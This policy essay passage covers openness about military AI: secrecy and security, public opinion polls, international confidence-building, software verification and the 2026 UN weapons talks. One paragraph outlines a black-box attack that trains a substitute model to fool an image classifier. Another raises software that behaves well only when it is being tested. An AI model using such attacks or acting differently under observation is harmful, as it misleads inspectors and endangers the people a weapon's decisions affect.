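The first row includes some results as well as rules because citizens cannot tell from published procedures alone whether anyone followed them. The six-month limit is arbitrary, but some limit is needed because officials could otherwise postpone an embarrassing report until after an election and still say truthfully that they intend to release it.

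### Testing the case for secrecy

Marijan's paper gives the main security argument against openness, which is that an enemy may use details of how a system works to poison its data or interfere with it. But Daily Planet, a newsletter, quotes a Lawfare article in which Sullivan argues that secrecy removes much of the outside scrutiny that normally restrains a technology. A military system may fail for years without the lawsuits and bad press that a failing civilian product may face.

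Both can be right about different facts, and a useful test is to ask what an enemy would do differently if it learned a given fact. An enemy that knew the alert threshold, the gaps in the training images or the disguises that work would repaint or rebuild its trucks. It could do little with the knowledge that the test office had lost staff, that a policy was two years late or that officers had dismissed a warning, facts that mainly embarrass the institution. The same is often true of the basic facts of a mistaken strike. The truck driver's family knows that he was carrying water, and an enemy that controls the area can inspect the wreck, so secrecy mostly hides the error from the citizens in whose name the force acted.

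Officials can exaggerate the security risks of disclosure. In the *Reynolds* case, the US government withheld an accident report that turned out to reveal little about secret equipment. But a harmless fact can become harmful in combination with others. Someone who knows a drone's camera and its usual altitude can estimate how much detail its images show. Embarrassment can also do military harm, since an enemy will use an admitted mistake as propaganda and an ally may close a base. But a government that accepts this kind of harm as grounds for secrecy can hide almost any failure.

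Secrecy also protects models less than one might expect. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2017), Nicolas Papernot and colleagues attacked an image classifier without knowing its design, weights or training data. They submitted images, recorded the labels it returned and used these to train a substitute model. They then altered images to fool the substitute, and the original classifier mislabelled about 84 percent of them. The images were handwritten digits, which are much simpler than drone video, and an enemy can seldom submit pictures to a military detector at will. But if a ministry builds its detector on a commercial model that anyone can rent, an enemy can test attacks on the commercial version. The ministry then has more reason to keep secret how its version differs than to conceal that it makes mistakes.

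### What the public thinks

Polls usually find that most people oppose autonomous weapons when the question mentions no particular enemy or war. Ipsos, a polling company, surveyed nearly 19,000 people in 28 countries between November 2020 and January 2021. It described weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, contrasted them with drones whose targets humans choose, and asked how people felt about the use of autonomous weapons in war. Sixty-two percent were opposed and 21 percent in favour. Among the opponents, 66 percent thought the weapons would cross a moral line and 53 percent thought they would be unaccountable. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a ban, commissioned the poll.

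Opinion depends heavily on context, however. In *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016), Michael Horowitz reported two survey experiments with Americans. Support for developing autonomous weapons was significantly higher when participants read that other countries or armed groups were developing them, and support for using the weapons was much higher when this would protect American troops. A poll that leaves out such details therefore may not predict what people will accept in a war.

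Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka found in *Autonomous Weapons and Ethical Judgments* (2022) that Americans were more averse to autonomous weapons than to drones under human control. Their later experiment, *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2024), tested how far such attitudes depend on three concerns: that the weapons cause accidents, that nobody would be responsible for the harm, and that killing by machine violates human dignity. Attitudes depended strongly on whether people thought the weapons would make more errors than systems under human control. The researchers found limited evidence that worries about dignity increased opposition, and no comparable result for responsibility.

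That is hard to explain if better accountability wins public support, especially since so many opponents in the Ipsos poll chose a lack of accountability as a reason. One explanation is that people who already dislike a weapon will agree with most of the objections a pollster offers. Another comes from *Political Accountability and Autonomous Weapons* (2015), an experiment by James Igoe Walsh. People told about a failed mission or civilian deaths still held political and military leaders responsible when the weapon was autonomous, and they also blamed its designers and programmers. If the public sees no responsibility gap, promising to close it may not change many minds. Philosophers could still be right that some of this blame is unfair.

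The researchers gathered all this evidence before the press reports on Lavender and the Minab strike, so it cannot show how those events affected opinion. More recent polls cover different subjects. The 2025 survey of 47 countries that Marijan cites also found that about 70 percent of respondents thought regulation was crucial, but its questions were about AI in general. In June 2025, 62 percent of American adults told Gallup that they had "a great deal" or "quite a lot" of confidence in the military. This is a measure of trust in an institution, and someone can have that trust and still oppose an autonomous weapon, or can support the weapon because it protects troops while distrusting the officials who report on its mistakes.

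None of these studies tested disclosure directly, for instance by telling some people that an armed force publishes its errors and others that it keeps them secret. The closest evidence comes from civilian government. *The Effect of Transparency on Trust in Government* (Grimmelikhuijsen et al., 2013) compares similar experiments in the Netherlands and South Korea. Transparency had a weak effect on trust in both countries and sometimes reduced it, more so in South Korea.

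A fall in trust can be the right response to a bad record, so a good experiment on military AI would vary both the record and whether people see it. It could describe a force with few errors to some people and a force with many to others, and show the error figures to only half of each group. If disclosure helps people calibrate their trust, those who see the figures should trust the force with few errors more than the one with many, while those who do not see them should trust both about equally.

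### Telling other governments

Governments want different information from each other than citizens want from their own government. A rival state has no vote with which to remove the defence minister, and it may care less about whether a drone kills the wrong people abroad than about whether a drone crossing its border is attacking or has malfunctioned. It also has to decide quickly, and it has reason to suspect that the other government's explanation is a lie.

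Diplomats use the term "confidence-building measures" for arrangements meant to reduce such suspicion. During the Cold War these included notice of military exercises and visits by observers. The United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (2024), noted frequent calls for similar measures on AI. The UN expert group on autonomous weapons put such measures on its timetable in 2023 and again in March 2024.

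Declarations are the easiest measure to take. A state can publish its doctrine or publicly rule out a use of AI, as Presidents Biden and Xi did in November 2024 when they agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was a statement of intent that neither country could verify, because neither can see inside the other's command system. It still had some value, because officials who wanted to break the commitment would have to explain why to their own colleagues.

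Marijan suggests a voluntary international registry to which states would send annual reports on military AI, including accidents and near misses. A neutral organisation such as the Red Cross could host and assess the data. She models the idea on the UN Register of Conventional Arms, to which more than 120 states reported in its best years. Far fewer do so now, and participation in an AI registry could fall in the same way. A voluntary registry would also probably attract the states that cause the least worry, at least at first.

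An accident in March 2022 showed why states might want to notify each other of incidents. India accidentally fired an unarmed BrahMos cruise missile, which flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan and crashed without killing anyone. India acknowledged this publicly two days later, and Pakistan complained that India had not told it at once. The two countries had agreed in 2005 to notify each other of ballistic missile tests, but the agreement did not cover cruise missiles. No AI was involved, but a drone whose AI miscalculates its position could cause the same kind of crisis.

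Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an agreement on autonomous systems in *AI and International Stability* (2021), modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. Under the 1972 agreement, American and Soviet warships followed common rules to avoid collisions, and their navies met regularly to discuss problems. The meetings may be as useful as the rules, because officers who already know each other are more likely to believe each other's messages in a crisis.

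A state that uses "malfunction" as an excuse for spying is less likely to be believed when a drone really does fail. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 percent chance that an intruding drone has malfunctioned, and its rival then sends a message calling the flight an accident. If the rival always sends such a message after a real accident but also sends one after half of its deliberate intrusions, the message should raise the estimate only to 33 percent. If the rival lies about only one deliberate intrusion in 20, the estimate should rise to 83 percent.

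States can share their methods of legal review and testing with much less risk than the results. They can explain who reviews an update or how testers simulate haze without revealing the results for any weapon. Countries with few specialists would benefit most from seeing these methods. A rival would learn how seriously a state takes testing, which is useful even if the rival cannot confirm that the testers follow the method.

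### Checking software from outside

Arms control has worked best with things that other states can count, such as missile silos, which satellites can photograph and inspectors can visit. Software is harder to count because it takes up no visible space and a state can copy it in seconds. A drone that waits for a person's approval in the morning might choose its own targets by the afternoon, with no change that a satellite could see.

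Foreign observers can learn little from a demonstration, because the owner can load different software afterwards or write software that behaves well only when observed. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars contained software that could detect an emissions test and reduce pollution while it lasted. Environmental regulators had physical access to the cars, but military inspectors might not get physical access to the system they are inspecting.

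Cryptography can help a state show a rival that a drone runs approved software without revealing how the software works. The state could give the rival a hash of the approved software, the same kind of short fingerprint that protects an audit log. An inspector who later gained access to a drone could compute the hash of the software on board and check whether the two matched. But the inspector would need to trust the equipment that read the drone's memory, and would see only the drones that the state presented. A match would also not show what the software does, so the approved software could still be an autonomous targeting program.

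Limits on where machines go and what they carry are easier to verify than limits on how they are controlled. Two states could agree, for example, that neither will fly armed drones within 20 kilometres of a disputed border unless a person is controlling them, but neither could check whether the other's drones were under human control. If they banned all armed drones from the area, radar could detect many violations, but both sides would have to give up human-controlled flights too. States might accept that along one border but not across a whole war zone.

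### The Political Declaration and the summits

The United States launched a *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in February 2023 and issued a revised version that November. It calls for legal reviews, testing throughout a system's life, training against automation bias, and senior officials' oversight of uses with serious consequences. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not. The revision left out the first version's call for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

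The declaration is not legally binding, and it mostly concerns what Marijan calls internal transparency. Methods, data sources and documentation should be open to audit by a state's own defence personnel. Endorsing states also agree to release "appropriate" information about how they carry out the measures. Each state decides what is appropriate, so it could publish one page of principles and claim to have complied. Still, the declaration gives journalists and legislators a list of practices to ask about.

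A separate series of summits, on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), has lost the support of the United States and China. Both backed the call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. At the second, in Seoul in 2024, the United States endorsed the final document but China did not. Neither signed at the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, where only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed a set of 20 principles. One of these principles was a mild commitment to disclosure, encouraging states to share information on their national oversight arrangements where security allows.

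### The UN decision of November 2026

The main talks on legal rules for lethal autonomous weapon systems take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026, after three years of work, its expert group agreed on elements for a future "instrument" on these systems. The lawyer Aurel Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), published on the *European Journal of International Law*'s blog, EJIL: Talk!, that the group's description of such a system is broad. It covers weapons and technology "operating together" that can find and attack a target without intervention by an operator. Earlier drafts required a closer technical link between the parts. Under a literal reading, truck-finding software that can feed data to an autonomous drone might count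 as part of a weapon and need a legal review. States that exchange declarations would first have to agree whether to include such software.

The group's drafts called for little disclosure by states. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the previous December, encouraged states to exchange legal review practices voluntarily, with allowances for national security and commercial secrets. It also required states to have effective "internal mechanisms" to investigate and report incidents that may have broken the laws of war, but this requirement did not entitle other states to see the results.

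At the final session, Russia's delegate asked the group to delete the paragraph on incidents, calling it an attempt to interfere in states' internal affairs, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Pakistan's delegate replied that "internal" was the operative word, since the text left each state free to design its own procedure. In a closing statement, another delegate, apparently Turkey's, showed a similar concern for national control, interpreting the report as leaving each state to conduct legal reviews in accordance with its own obligations.

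The sharpest disagreement over transparency was about whether to require autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Pakistan argued that without traceability and explainability, nobody could investigate a strike afterwards or hold a person accountable for it. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep the requirement because it helped put the ban on indiscriminate attacks into practice. Russia objected that the terms were unclear and offered to help define them. The objection was reasonable for explainability, but traceability is much easier to define because states could list the records a weapon must keep. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), the final report removed all four terms, and Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening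 the text.

In November the treaty's members met in Geneva to decide what to do with the report. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed, according to *'Killer robots'* (2026), a Reuters story in The News International. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes how supporters of a treaty gave way during the last night. A proposal for a protocol became a proposal for an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. By half past three in the morning Russia had still not accepted the word "negotiate", so the states settled on "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Løvold favours a treaty and considers the result a failure.

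The agreement of 21 November gives states two years to develop the rules but does not settle whether they will be legally binding. The meeting's Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, called it a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks. Campaigners fear that the technology will spread faster than the negotiations progress. The text is consistent with both views, since it commits states to developing rules but lets any of the treaty's 128 members block the result.

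Some observers and former military officials therefore want states to consider a separate process, The News International reports. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines took that route in 1997, and the United States, Russia and China never joined their treaty. A similar agreement on autonomous weapons might also lack the states that build most of them. Its members could still require one another to report malfunctions and publish investigations, and would learn in practice how much they can disclose without helping an enemy.
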